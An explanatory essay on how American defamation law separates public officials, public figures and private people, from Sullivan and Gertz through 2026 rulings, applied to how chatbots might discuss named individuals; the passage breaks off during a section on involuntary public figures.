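# Public figures, private people and how language models should talk about them

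## The question and the American law behind it

Under American defamation law, a politician or film star who sues over a false and damaging statement must prove far more about the speaker's fault than an ordinary person must. Courts have spent some sixty years working out who counts as public and who as private. Companies that build chatbots now face a similar problem, because users ask about other people by name and a good answer depends a great deal on who the person is.

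Suppose three users each ask a chatbot a question. The first asks whether a senator voted on a bill that would benefit a company the senator owns shares in. The second asks whether the organiser of a campaign against a new pipeline has been arrested at protests, and whether her marriage broke up. The third has watched a viral video of a fight in a supermarket and asks who the man standing at the back is and where he works.

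If the model shares whatever it can find, it helps the first user but gives the last one a stranger's workplace, possibly that of the wrong person. A rule against discussing the conduct of named individuals protects the man in the supermarket, but it also prevents a voter from checking a senator's record. A compromise between the two rules does not settle the organiser's case, because her arrests are relevant to the campaign she chose to lead and her marriage is not. Publicness, meaning how far a person's life and conduct are open to public discussion, varies across these three people, and for the organiser it also varies by subject.

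### How a model comes to say things about a person

A language model learns to predict text from a very large collection that includes news stories, biographies, court reports and forum gossip about huge numbers of named people. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make plausible continuations more probable, and mostly doesn't store the documents themselves. What the model can later produce about someone depends on how often, and how consistently, that person appeared in the text. Even when the text contained little about a person, the model can write a fluent biography with an employer, a degree and perhaps a criminal charge that belong to somebody else or to nobody. A false statement that a model generates and presents as fact is usually called a hallucination.

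Many chatbots also search the web and feed the retrieved pages to the model before it answers. This gives the model more recent information and the user sources to check. But the model can repeat mistakes from those pages, and it can treat two people who share a name as one person.

AI companies try to steer their models with behaviour specifications, documents that set out how the models should act. These documents already have passages on named people. Anyone drafting one has to decide how to distinguish a public figure, such as a senator, from a private person, and American judges have been making that distinction since the 1960s.

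### From officials to public figures

Defamation is a false statement of fact, communicated to someone else, that damages a person's reputation. Libel is defamation in written or broadcast form. The cases below depend mostly on fault, meaning how badly the speaker behaved in getting the fact wrong. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care to find out whether the statement is true. Actual malice, which is much harder to prove, means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite its name, actual malice does not depend on ill will, so a reporter who loathes the mayor but believes the story acts without it.

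The term took on its constitutional meaning in the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964). In 1960 the newspaper had run a full-page advertisement from a committee defending Martin Luther King Jr., which described the mistreatment of civil rights protesters in Montgomery, Alabama. The advertisement wrongly said that students had sung "My Country, 'Tis of Thee" on the Capitol steps (they sang the national anthem), that their dining hall had been padlocked, and that police had arrested King seven times rather than four. L. B. Sullivan, the elected commissioner who supervised the city's police, sued, although the advertisement didn't name him. Only about 35 copies of the paper had reached Montgomery County, and Sullivan did not try to prove a financial loss, but the jury awarded him the full $500,000 he had asked for.

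Under Alabama law, jurors could presume harm once they found that the words were damaging and referred to the plaintiff. The publisher's only defence on the facts was to prove the words true in every detail. Justice William Brennan, writing for the Supreme Court, reasoned that such a rule would lead critics of government to withhold even true statements, because they doubted they could prove them in court or feared the expense of trying. The award was a thousand times the maximum fine under Alabama's criminal libel statute, and the *Times* faced further suits over the same advertisement. The Court therefore barred public officials from recovering damages for falsehoods about their official conduct unless they prove actual malice.

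Sullivan could not. The newspaper's staff had failed to check the advertisement against stories in their own files, but they had relied on the good reputation of its sponsors. An accurate story in a filing cabinet, Brennan wrote, does not establish that the people responsible for publication knew anything was false. (A language model can be in a comparable position, when its training text contains the correct account of an event that its answer gets wrong.)

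Justices Hugo Black and Arthur Goldberg wanted to go further and give critics of official conduct complete immunity. According to the excerpts in the National Constitution Center's *New York Times Company v. Sullivan (1964)*, Goldberg would not have extended that immunity to attacks on an official's private conduct or on a private citizen, because "purely private defamation" has little to do with self-government. So in 1964 there were already two ways to draw the line, by person and by subject.

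The next two plaintiffs did not hold government posts. Wally Butts was athletic director at the University of Georgia, but a private association paid his salary. The *Saturday Evening Post* had accused him of passing Georgia's plays to the coach of the University of Alabama before a football game. Edwin Walker was a former general who had left the Army for politics. The Associated Press had reported that he led a charge against federal marshals during the 1962 riot over the enrolment of James Meredith, a black student, at the University of Mississippi. The U.S. Supreme Court decided the two cases together in *Curtis Publishing Co. v. Butts* (1967).

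Justice John Marshall Harlan and three colleagues would have let public figures win without proving actual malice if they showed an extreme departure from the standards of responsible publishers. A majority instead agreed with Chief Justice Earl Warren that the same test should apply to public figures and officials, because the opinions and actions of public figures on public issues often matter to citizens as much as those of officials. Butts kept his award, which the trial judge had cut from $3,060,000 to $460,000, but Walker lost his. The magazine in Butts's case had had time to investigate, yet nobody there looked at the notes of the insurance salesman who claimed to have overheard Butts on a faulty telephone connection, or watched film of the game. The news agency in Walker's case had relied on a competent correspondent at the scene of a riot.

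Harlan also remarked in passing that Butts had become a public figure perhaps by position alone, while Walker had done so by pushing himself into the "vortex" of a controversy. Later courts used much the same distinction to define separate classes of public figures.

### The subject or the person

In *Rosenbloom v. Metromedia* (1971), three U.S. Supreme Court justices proposed looking at the subject of the story rather than at who the plaintiff was, as the Court had in both earlier decisions. Philadelphia police had arrested George Rosenbloom, a distributor of nudist magazines. A local radio station twice reported that police had seized 3,000 "obscene" books before changing the description to "reportedly obscene". Later bulletins did not name him but referred to a "smut literature racket". After a jury acquitted him of the obscenity charges, Rosenbloom sued and won $275,000, an amount that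 reflected the judge's reduction of the punitive damages. An appeals court overturned the award and the Supreme Court upheld that decision, but the eight justices who heard the case produced five opinions, none with more than three votes.

Brennan's plurality opinion held that the public's interest is in the event, and is no weaker when a participant was previously unknown. The city had a stake in how police enforced its obscenity laws whether the man they arrested was a famous distributor or ran a corner newsstand. Anyone involved in a matter of "public or general concern" would therefore have to prove actual malice. If the fight in the supermarket video counted as such a matter, the man in it would have to prove actual malice, just as the senator would, for any falsehood about his part in the fight.

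The approach lasted three years, until the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974) again made the rule depend on who the person was. That decision remains the source of the modern classes. In 1968 a Chicago policeman named Nuccio shot and killed a youth named Nelson, and was convicted of second-degree murder. Nelson's family hired a lawyer, Elmer Gertz, to sue the policeman for damages. *American Opinion*, a monthly that published the views of the anti-communist John Birch Society, then ran an article presenting the murder trial as part of a Communist campaign against the police. Its author described Gertz as an architect of the "frame-up", called him a "Leninist" and a "Communist-fronter", and implied that he had a criminal record.

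All of that was false. Gertz had attended the coroner's inquest and filed the family's civil claims, but he had no part in the prosecution and never discussed the policeman with the press. The magazine's managing editor did not verify the article and knew nothing about Gertz beyond what it contained. A jury awarded Gertz $50,000. The trial judge then set the verdict aside, reasoning much as Brennan later would in *Rosenbloom*, and the appeals court upheld the judge because the article concerned a public issue and Gertz had not proved actual malice. The editor was careless, but failing to investigate does not by itself prove actual malice, which requires that the publisher was aware the story was probably false.

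The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Lewis Powell gave two reasons for treating private people differently. The first was that officials and public figures usually have much better access to the media, so they can more easily contradict a falsehood about themselves. The second, to which Powell gave more weight, was fairness. People who seek office accept closer scrutiny, and most public figures have taken prominent roles or stepped forward to influence a controversy, while private people have done neither. Powell concluded that private people are both more vulnerable to injury and "more deserving of recovery".

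Brennan had already attacked both arguments in *Rosenbloom*, where the plaintiff's side had made them. He wrote that a denial rarely catches up with the original charge, and that the press may be no more interested in a minor official's reply than in a private citizen's. If private people lack access to the press, states could guarantee them a chance to respond. On the argument that public figures accept the risk, he called it "at best, a legal fiction" that they have opened their whole lives to inspection while everyone else has kept theirs hidden. He added that distinguishing between public and private people could have the perverse effect of discouraging discussion of public issues that involve private citizens while protecting discussion of parts of a celebrity's life that are of no public concern.

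Powell conceded much of this in a footnote in *Gertz*, where he granted that the truth rarely catches up with a lie and added only that rebuttal can be inadequate without being irrelevant. The argument from access is even weaker for a chatbot, because it answers one user in private and even a senator may never learn that there is something to rebut. The argument from accepted scrutiny holds up better for chatbots, because it depends on whether the person did something to invite scrutiny, which the man in the supermarket did not.

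*Rosenbloom* would also have required judges to decide, case by case, which topics the public has a legitimate interest in, and Powell doubted the wisdom of giving them that job. The Court also thought it infeasible to weigh press freedom against reputation afresh in every lawsuit, since the results would be unpredictable. It chose broad rules instead, and admitted that the reasons for such a rule will not hold in every case it covers. A company writing instructions for a model that answers millions of questions faces much the same choice between broad rules and case-by-case judgment.

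*Gertz* lets states set their own standard of fault for suits by private people, as long as they require some fault. In practice, the standard is usually negligence. A private plaintiff who proves only negligence can recover for actual injury, including humiliation and mental anguish, but cannot collect presumed or punitive damages. Elmer Gertz got a new trial because his jury had been allowed to impose liability without finding fault. Justice Harry Blackmun had joined Brennan in *Rosenbloom* and still preferred that view, but he supplied the fifth vote in *Gertz* because he thought a settled rule mattered more.

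*Gertz* and the decisions before it leave five classes, and courts have developed (and still dispute) tests for telling them apart:

- A public official is a government employee with, or appearing to have, substantial responsibility for public affairs.
- An all-purpose public figure is so famous or powerful that the law treats them as public on every subject.
- A limited-purpose public figure is public only in relation to a particular controversy they entered.
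- An involuntary public figure becomes public in relation to a controversy without having sought a part in it.
- A private figure is anyone else, and can usually win a defamation suit by proving negligence.

The senator belongs to the first class and the pipeline organiser to the third. The man in the supermarket is probably a private figure, though a court might conceivably call him an involuntary public one. These classes are also not enough to guide a chatbot, because defamation law covers only false statements. A model that correctly names the man's employer has not defamed him, even if the answer is objectionable for other reasons.

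### Where the rule stands

On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court declined to reconsider the actual malice rule in a case brought by Alan Dershowitz, a law professor who had defended President Donald Trump at the 2020 impeachment trial. Dershowitz had sued CNN for $300 million over its coverage of his remarks there, Whitehurst (2026) reported for the Associated Press. At the trial, he had argued that a president cannot be impeached for conduct driven by a wish to win re-election. According to the ABA Journal, he complained that CNN's commentators ignored his qualification about bribery and other conduct for personal financial gain. CNN replied that other major outlets had understood him the same way, and that it had put him on air twice soon afterwards, which is the kind of access Powell had in mind.

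The National Constitution Center noted that it takes four justices to accept a case, and only two said they would have taken this one. The Court gave no reasons, and such a refusal leaves the law unchanged without endorsing it. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented in *Alan M. Dershowitz v. Cable News Network, Inc* (2026), in a short opinion that Justice Neil Gorsuch joined. Quoting earlier opinions, Thomas wrote that making public figures prove actual malice has "no relation to the text, history, or structure of the Constitution". According to Thomas, the founding generation believed that public figures had, if anything, stronger claims to damages than other people.

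If a majority of the justices agreed with Thomas, states could write their own fault rules for senators and celebrities, and whether a plaintiff is a public figure might matter much less in court than it does now. Thomas did not address Powell's two reasons for treating public and private people differently. His dissent is about what the Constitution requires, so a company writing rules for a model could still find those reasons persuasive.

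## How courts decide who is public, and on which subjects

Judges, rather than juries, decide which class a plaintiff belongs to, and their decision often settles the lawsuit because actual malice is so hard to prove. The tests are short but hard to apply to real people, and trial judges, appeals courts and the Supreme Court have repeatedly reached different answers on the same facts.

### Officials and household names

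The leading definition of a public official comes from a libel case about a county-owned ski and recreation area in New Hampshire. Frank Baer ran the area and answered to three elected commissioners. During the 1950s, residents argued over whether he and the commissioners were making good enough use of the site, and in 1959 the state legislature gave control of it to a new five-man commission. A columnist in the local paper then asked, "What happened to all the money last year? and every other year?", according to FIRE's *Rosenblatt v. Baer*, a case summary from a free-speech group. Baer sued for libel and won in the state courts.

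In *Rosenblatt v. Baer* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that result. It held that criticism of how a public body operates does not defame the people in charge unless there is evidence that readers thought it was aimed at them. Justice Brennan's opinion also gave the usual definition of a public official, which includes employees who merely appear to the public to have substantial responsibility. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, he left the trial judge to decide whether Baer qualified.

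Because it matters how a job appears to the public, a resident who wonders where the money went does not need to know how the county is organised. But the job must invite scrutiny apart from the accusation in dispute. In a footnote, Brennan gave the example of a night watchman accused of stealing state secrets. The public would take an interest in him, but that interest would not make him a public official. In 1979 the U.S. Supreme Court added that the category of public officials has no precise boundaries but cannot include every public employee.

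For people who qualify, the range of open subjects is wide. *Sullivan* concerned official conduct, but later in 1964 the Court extended the rule to anything that might touch on an official's fitness for office. That includes dishonesty and improper motives, even when they also affect the official's private character. A senator's shares in a company that would gain from a bill are well within that range.

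All-purpose public figures need not hold any office. *Gertz* required clear evidence of general fame or notoriety in the community, together with "pervasive involvement in the affairs of society". Judge Tamm (1980) put the test more plainly for the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., in *Eric Waldbaum, Appellant, v. Fairchild Publications, Inc*. The person must be a celebrity whose name is a "household word" and whose ideas and actions the public follows with great interest. A judge can look at surveys of name recognition, earlier press coverage, and whether other people change their conduct or ideas because of what the plaintiff does. It also matters whether the plaintiff has successfully avoided attention. In Tamm's view, most of the public need not know the name, as long as a large percentage of well-informed citizens do.

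Tamm reasoned that someone famous in one field can be treated as public on every subject because their influence carries over to other fields. Businesses and politicians pay heavily for athletes and entertainers to endorse products and candidates, so the press may presume that a celebrity has influence in many areas. He acknowledged the odd result that a person who falls just short of household fame and has joined no controversy is private, while a much less famous campaigner is public on the subject of the campaign. Tamm thought this was right because nobody can presume that the near-celebrity has broad influence, while the campaigner is trying to exert influence.

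Courts seldom find that anyone meets the all-purpose standard. In *Quincy Wilson v. The Daily Gazette Company*, Justice Davis (2003), writing for West Virginia's highest court, listed people who had met it, including Clint Eastwood, Johnny Carson, Carol Burnett and William F. Buckley Jr. The list also included Chase Masterson, an actress from *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine*, so at least one judge has not taken "household word" literally. William Tavoulareas, the president of the oil company Mobil, did not qualify because he was much less famous outside business circles than they were.

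The plaintiff in the West Virginia case was a 17-year-old who had shared the award for the state's best high-school football player and had signed to play for West Virginia University. A newspaper had reported an allegation that he behaved lewdly after a championship basketball game. The trial judge classed him as a public figure without specifying which kind, so Davis considered each kind. She concluded that his reputation among people who follow school sports was too limited to make him an all-purpose public figure. The newspaper also could not rely on his father's career in professional football.

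Whether local fame can make someone public on every subject depends partly on what *Gertz* meant by "the community". Tamm concluded that a plaintiff does not need national fame and that judges should ask how well known the person was where the statement circulated. If a publication reached well beyond the plaintiff's town, he suggested, a court might treat the plaintiff as public for readers in the town and private for everyone else. Davis quoted Tamm's point that national fame is unnecessary, but required fame across the state. So, at least in some courts and for a local audience, a locally famous person can be public on every subject if they are also deeply involved in public affairs. A test based on circulation is awkward to apply to a chatbot, which has no circulation area and may answer questions about a small-town celebrity for a neighbour or for someone on another continent.

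### The three steps of *Waldbaum*

Most public figures are public only on some subjects, and courts usually start with the *Waldbaum* opinion to work out which. Eric Waldbaum became president of Greenbelt Consumer Services, the country's second-largest consumer cooperative, in 1971. He fought for unit pricing, which lets shoppers compare brands by price per ounce or pound, and for open dating, which puts readable dates on food. He also held meetings, open to the press and the public, on subjects from supermarket practices to fuel allocation.

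The cooperative's board dismissed Waldbaum in March 1976. *Supermarket News*, a trade paper, reported the dismissal in five sentences on page 35 and said the cooperative had been losing money and cutting back. Waldbaum sued for $75,000, saying both claims were false. He admitted that he could not prove actual malice, so the case depended entirely on whether he was a public figure.

Under Tamm's method, the judge begins by isolating the public controversy. It has to be a real dispute that people were already discussing, and a reasonable person must have expected its outcome to affect others besides the participants. Press coverage alone does not establish this, since any plaintiff in a media libel case has had some coverage. A general concern, such as the cost of living, is too vague. The subject need not be political, however, and the judge may not ask whether the public ought to care about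 it, because that would let courts decide what citizens should debate. (Judges do still have to decide whose lives a dispute affects, which is not so very different.)

The result can depend on how broadly the judge defines the controversy. A narrow one, such as whether a particular supermarket should print dates on its milk, has few participants, many of whom may be prominent in it. In a broad one, such as how the country should regulate food, hardly anyone has much influence. Tamm declined to favor either approach, noting that someone with a major role in a smaller dispute is a public figure on that dispute but a private person on the larger one around it.

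The court next examines the plaintiff's part in the controversy, which must be more than trivial or tangential. The plaintiff must have been trying to influence the outcome or have held a position from which a reasonable person would expect them to affect it. A doctor in an earlier West Virginia case plainly did enough. After withdrawing from state-funded health programmes, he wrote at least fifty letters about them to newspapers, officials and other doctors, and often urged colleagues to join his protest. Answering a reporter's questions, or replying to an accusation in the press, does not by itself count as joining the debate.

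Finally, the false statement must be germane, meaning related to the controversy that made the person public. Tamm read this fairly generously, reasoning that a participant's talents, education, experience and motives can be germane because they may help the public decide whether to listen to that person. A falsehood wholly unrelated to the controversy gets no special protection.

Tamm ruled against Waldbaum, finding that people were already debating both cooperatives as a form of business and Greenbelt's particular policies. An executive does not become public just by running a prominent company, since many executives only carry out and announce policies that others have made. But Waldbaum had shaped Greenbelt's policies himself and promoted them across the industry. The sentence about losses was germane because the financial results of a company that adopts unit pricing are evidence about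 whether other companies should adopt it.

Throughout, the judge takes the viewpoint of a reasonable person looking at all the facts. If the reporter's beliefs decided the matter, people could not tell in advance what conduct would make them lose their private status. A test based on the plaintiff's beliefs would require reporters to guess at the private thoughts of everyone they wrote about.

### The Fourth Circuit's five factors

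The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas, uses a different list, which it set out in *Fitzgerald v. Penthouse* (1982). To show that a plaintiff is a limited-purpose public figure, the defendant must establish that:

1. the plaintiff had access to channels of effective communication;
2. the plaintiff voluntarily took a role of special prominence in a public controversy;
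3. the plaintiff sought to influence the outcome of that controversy;
4. the controversy existed before the defendant published the statement; and
5. the plaintiff was still a public figure when the defendant published it.

The example of the pipeline organiser shows where the two tests agree and differ. Suppose she founded her campaign three years ago, speaks at county hearings and writes a monthly column in the regional newspaper. A website then falsely claims that police arrested her for wrecking a digger at a protest, that a rival energy company secretly pays her, and that her marriage ended because she had an affair.

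Under *Waldbaum*, the pipeline dispute is a public controversy because residents were already arguing about it and the result will affect landowners and gas customers who have taken no part. She leads one side. The supposed arrest and payments are germane because they concern her conduct in the campaign and her motives, respectively. She would have to prove actual malice to win on either statement. The supposed affair has no bearing on whether to build the pipeline, so on that statement she is a private figure and would usually have to prove only negligence.

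She also satisfies all five of the Fourth Circuit's factors on the pipeline. None of them includes germaneness, but a judge can reach the same result on the affair by asking which controversy the statement belongs to. If it belongs to a dispute between husband and wife, there is no public controversy for her to be prominent in.

The two tests could lead to different results if her circumstances changed. Suppose she has no column, reporters ignore her, and she built the campaign by knocking on doors. Her lack of access to the media would count directly against public status in the Fourth Circuit. Tamm treated access mainly as something prominent people can be expected to have, so her leadership might be enough to make her a public figure under *Waldbaum*. Or suppose the website publishes its story twelve years after the company abandoned the pipeline, when she works as a dental receptionist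 in another state. A judge applying the Fourth Circuit's fifth factor would have to consider whether she is still a public figure, but *Waldbaum* has no separate step for that.

### Three plaintiffs the Supreme Court found to be private

Both tests draw on three decisions from the late 1970s in which the Supreme Court kept the class of limited-purpose public figures small. The plaintiffs were a wealthy woman going through a divorce, a scientist with government grants, and a man who had failed to appear before a grand jury.

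Mary Alice Firestone separated from her husband, an heir to the Firestone tyre fortune, and went to court in Florida to seek financial support. He counterclaimed for divorce, alleging extreme cruelty and adultery. The judge discounted much of the testimony about affairs on both sides and granted the divorce after concluding that neither spouse was "domesticated". *Time* reported that the husband had won his divorce "on grounds of extreme cruelty and adultery", although the judge had made no finding of adultery. A jury awarded her $100,000 for libel.

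In *Time, Inc. v. Firestone* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected *Time*'s argument that the divorce was a public controversy because Florida's supreme court had called it a *cause célèbre*. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that treating every controversy that interests the public as a "public controversy" would revive the *Rosenbloom* approach, which *Gertz* had abandoned. Firestone had no special prominence in society, "other than perhaps Palm Beach society", and she had not chosen to publicise her marriage. She had gone to court because only a court could dissolve it. The few press conferences she may have held during the case did not change her status.

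Rehnquist also refused to require actual malice for every inaccurate report of a court case. He reasoned that most people are in court to seek the only remedy open to them or to defend themselves. However, the Court did not let Firestone's $100,000 award stand, and sent the case back because no Florida court had found that *Time* was at fault.

The scientist Ronald Hutchinson studied aggression in animals, including how they clench their jaws under stress. NASA and the Navy hoped his work would help with the problems of confining people in spacecraft and under the sea. In April 1975 Senator William Proxmire gave three federal agencies his monthly "Golden Fleece" award for wasteful spending because they had put almost half a million dollars into the research over seven years. In a press release sent to 275 members of the news media, Proxmire claimed that Hutchinson had "made a fortune from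 his monkeys". A newsletter with the same main points went to about 100,000 people.

The lower courts treated Hutchinson as a public figure on the subject of his federal funding because he had sought the grants, local newspapers had covered them, and some news outlets had carried his reply to Proxmire. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979). Chief Justice Warren Burger pointed out that Hutchinson's access to the press came only after the alleged libel, when he responded to it. The only wider issue Proxmire's side could identify was general concern about public spending. If that were enough, everyone who benefited from a research grant could become a public figure.

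Burger then wrote that people accused of defamation cannot "create their own defense by making the claimant a public figure", the rule for which lawyers most often cite the case. Without it, a publisher could make an accusation damaging enough to draw attention to its target, then cite that attention as a reason to demand proof of actual malice. Judges therefore assess a person's status as it stood before the statement appeared. Davis applied this rule in West Virginia when she gave no weight to a university web page about the young athlete that went up after the newspaper articles.

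The rule is harder to apply when one publisher makes an accusation and another repeats it months later, because the later publisher did not create the publicity. But the target has usually done nothing more than be accused, which is not the kind of participation either test requires. A chatbot that answers from months of posts about the man in the supermarket is much like the later publisher. Heavy coverage of him shows that people are curious, but it is weak evidence that he took part in a public controversy.

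On the same day as *Hutchinson*, the Court decided the case of Ilya Wolston, whose aunt and uncle had pleaded guilty to spying for the Soviet Union. A grand jury in New York summoned him several times while investigating Soviet agents. In July 1958 he failed to appear, after telling the authorities that he was too depressed to travel. At the contempt hearing his pregnant wife became hysterical on the witness stand, and he agreed to plead guilty. Newspapers in New York and Washington ran 15 stories that mentioned these events over six weeks, then mostly stopped covering him. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, but a 1974 book about the KGB listed him as a Soviet agent.

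In *Wolston v. Reader's Digest Association* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court found it more accurate to say that Wolston had been "dragged unwillingly into the controversy" than that he had entered the public eye voluntarily by defying the summons, as the lower courts thought. Rehnquist accepted that the contempt charge was newsworthy, but wrote that a private person does not automatically become a public figure by being involved in something that attracts attention. Wolston had not used his refusal to protest against the investigation or to win public sympathy, and he never discussed it with the press. The Court also rejected the argument that anyone who commits a crime becomes a public figure on the subject of the conviction, since this would create an "open season" on convicted people.

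Rehnquist had trouble identifying the controversy, since nobody in 1958 was publicly debating whether Soviet espionage was desirable. The publisher proposed a debate about how officials had investigated suspected spies. The Court accepted that for the sake of argument because Wolston's part in it was too small to make him a public figure. In effect, the choice of controversy had become less important than what the plaintiff did in it.

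Justice Harry Blackmun agreed with the result but thought Rehnquist had made the class too narrow. He read Rehnquist's opinion to mean that a person becomes public on an issue only by stepping onto a literal or figurative platform to argue for a view. The test in *Waldbaum*, decided a year later, is somewhat broader because a plaintiff can also qualify if their role in the controversy is likely to affect its outcome.

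### Whether public status fades

The book came out sixteen years after Wolston's conviction. He argued in the lower courts that even if he had once been a public figure, he had since become private again. Both courts rejected the argument, and he dropped it at the Supreme Court. Because the majority decided that he had never been a public figure, it left open whether a person can lose that status over time.

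Blackmun, joined by Justice Thurgood Marshall, would have decided the case on that ground. He thought the passage of time had weakened both of the reasons behind *Gertz*. Wolston might have been able to get a denial into the newspapers in 1958, but it would "strain credulity" to suppose he could have done so in 1974. And if he had accepted some risk of scrutiny by ignoring the summons, he had spent the following years trying to regain his anonymity. Blackmun accepted that, on this view, the same person could be public for a news report and private for a later history of the same event. Historians would face a greater risk of liability, but he thought this was fair because they have time to check their facts and a reporter on a deadline may not.

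Justice Brennan, dissenting, thought that Wolston had become a public figure in 1958 and remained one despite the passage of time, because Soviet espionage and Wolston's part in it were still legitimate topics of debate. Much as he had in *Rosenbloom*, Brennan focused on the subject, unlike Blackmun, who had considered what happened to the person in the intervening years. Brennan's approach gives more protection to people writing history. But people may debate an important subject for a century, and someone with a small part in it would then remain a public figure for life.

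All-purpose public figures may keep that status longer. Tamm suggested that a retired celebrity whom the press still follows can remain a public figure, because that person can still get a reply published and may still have influence. For limited-purpose figures, the Fourth Circuit's fifth factor allows the status to fade but does not specify how long that takes. In 1984, a federal court in Georgia treated a former University of Alabama football player as a public figure in a suit over 1979 articles about a blow he had struck in a 1961 game. The case is not a clean test of whether the status lasts, because the articles came out of a 1979 interview he had given about the incident.

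The disagreement matters for language models because their training text mixes recent news with reports that are decades old. A model that follows Brennan could discuss someone who was involved long ago whenever the subject is still debated. A model that follows Blackmun would also have to consider how much time has passed and what the person has done since.

### Social media and recent rulings

Justice Neil Gorsuch has argued that the class of public figures is now too large. The son of a former Albanian prime minister had sued over a book about arms dealing, and in *Berisha v. Lawson* (2021) the Supreme Court refused to hear his appeal. Gorsuch dissented, objecting that private citizens can become public figures on social media "overnight". He feared that the actual malice rule, which the Court had designed to leave room for honest mistakes, now protected people who spread falsehoods online.

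A 2023 review of fifteen years of published opinions found that courts rarely classed an otherwise private person as a limited-purpose public figure solely for posting on social media. Judges still looked for engagement with news organisations as the sign that someone had stepped forward to influence a controversy, and they had not created a special test for the internet.

That evidence only partly answers the complaint. Published opinions leave out people who never sued because a lawyer warned them that they might count as public. The emphasis on news organisations may also come to look dated, since an influencer who campaigns to millions of followers and never speaks to a reporter can reach more people than many newspapers. But the rulings are fairly reassuring for someone who merely appears in a viral video, like the man in the supermarket, who has not even posted anything.

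Some well-known plaintiffs still count as public figures. In 2025 a federal judge in New York, Lewis Liman, treated the actor and director Justin Baldoni as one in litigation against the actress Blake Lively and the *New York Times*, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. But a Connecticut ruling the following year showed that frequent television appearances are not always enough to make someone a public figure.

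Carlon Colker is a doctor whose celebrity patients include Vince McMahon, the founder of the wrestling company WWE. A former WWE employee who was suing McMahon went to court to get Colker's records of her treatment, and her lawyer, Ann Callis, repeated allegations about that treatment at a press conference. Colker sued Callis for defamation. Judge Sarah Russell refused to dismiss his suit on 13 March 2026, according to *When Celebrity Doctors Aren’t Celebrities*, an account of the case by the law firm Hinckley Allen.

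Callis had argued that Colker was public in every possible way. Colker had appeared on television with the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal, worked as a medical correspondent for Fox and published on health and wellness. Russell found no clear evidence of general fame. She was willing to assume that he had joined a public controversy about alternative treatments, but the statements at issue did not arise from that debate because they concerned his care of a single patient. She also declined to class him as an involuntary public figure, because the record did not show enough media attention to the WWE litigation.

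Russell's view of what is germane was narrower than Tamm's. In *Waldbaum*, a cooperative's losses were germane because they were evidence about the policies its president promoted. A lawyer could similarly argue that a doctor's treatment of one patient is evidence about whether the public should trust his medical advice. But that argument would make almost anything professionals do at work germane once they have spoken publicly about their field, and an ordinary doctor who wrote one newspaper column might lose protection against false claims of malpractice. The ruling is also provisional, because Russell was deciding only whether the case could proceed, and Callis may raise the issue again after the two sides have exchanged evidence.

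In March 2023 the *New York Times* reported that Kai Spears, a University of Alabama basketball player, had been a passenger in a car at the scene of a fatal shooting. He had not been there. Awful Announcing, a sports media site, reported that he had already gone back to his dormitory and had been mistaken for a team manager. On 20 August 2026 a federal jury in Alabama awarded him $9.25 million for defamation, according to CBS News' *New York Times defamed ex-college basketball player Kai Spears* (2026).

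Spears went to trial as a private figure, so under Alabama law he could establish liability by proving negligence. The judge, Annemarie Carney Axon, called him "a private individual" but treated the shooting as a topic of public concern. *Gertz* allows that combination, whereas under *Rosenbloom* the public topic would have made his private status irrelevant. In *Public figures, private figures and why the difference matters*, Kennedy (2026) cites a reporter who covered the trial as saying that the two sides had agreed on his status beforehand because he was a walk-on, a player without an athletic scholarship. The verdict shows how private status can help a plaintiff, but the judge did not have to decide whether college players are public figures.

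His status does not protect the whole award, either. About $7.5 million of it was for punitive damages. Under *Gertz*, even a private plaintiff must prove actual malice to receive punitive damages when the subject is of public concern. Kennedy expects the newspaper to appeal that part.

Commentators have disagreed about players like Spears. In *New York Times Loses Effort to Block Kai Spears Defamation Action*, the law professor Jonathan Turley (2023) saw a basis for calling him public, because he was a "sports sensation" and had made public statements. In *The Gist of It*, McCann and Chavez-Salinas (2026) urge courts not to class college athletes as public too readily. They argue that although these athletes can now earn money from their names and images, and the public recognises more of them, many remain obscure and have little ability to answer a false report.

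The West Virginia decision supports them. The newspaper had asked for a rule that amateur athletes become public figures by choosing to play in public events. Davis rejected the rule because playing on a school football team or a college golf team is not a controversy. By that reasoning, even a star would be private in relation to a shooting he had nothing to do with, unless he was famous enough to be an all-purpose public figure.

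The *Times* may still try to reopen the question. Its lawyer pointed out at trial that Spears received a full scholarship for the season after the article. But it would be difficult for the newspaper to withdraw from an agreement made before trial, and judges assess status as it stood before publication, when Spears was still a walk-on.

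## People who become public without choosing to

The class of involuntary public figures comes from a single sentence in *Gertz*. Justice Powell wrote that someone might hypothetically become a public figure "through no purposeful action of his own", but that true examples must be "exceedingly rare". He gave no example and did not explain how a judge would recognise such a person.

The sentence fits badly with Powell's main reason for treating public figures differently, which was that they have usually invited scrutiny. Involuntary public figures have not sought attention, yet they must prove actual malice just as a senator must. His other reason, access to the media, applies to them a little better, because reporters usually want to hear from a person at the centre of a disaster. But that interest seldom lasts, and under *Hutchinson* a plaintiff does not become a public figure by getting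 a reply to the libel into the news.

Justice Brennan offered a better justification in 1985, when he wrote that the actual malice rule has to cover "the major figures around which a controversy rages", whether or not they set out to influence it. He was dissenting from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision not to hear a newspaper's appeal. *A Family Affair?* (Strasser, 2013), a survey of how lower courts have used the class, describes the case. Michael Milkovich coached high-school wrestling in Ohio. After spectators and wrestlers fought at one of his team's meets, the state athletic association censured him, and a columnist at the newspaper suggested that he had lied about the fight in court. Ohio's highest court classed him as private because he had never tried to influence the controversy.

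On that view, the class exists for the sake of public debate, since nobody can discuss who was to blame for the fight without discussing the coach. Brennan made much the same argument in *Rosenbloom*, but this version covers only the main participants. Courts have disagreed about how to limit the class to them.

### The air-traffic controller

On 1 December 1974, an airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, D.C., hit Mount Weather in Virginia, killing 92 people. Merle Dameron was the only air-traffic controller on duty. He testified for many hours at public hearings, and newspapers often printed his name and picture. Eight years later, *The Washingtonian* magazine published an article about a different crash. A sidebar mentioned that controllers had been "assigned partial blame" for a few accidents, including the one in 1974.

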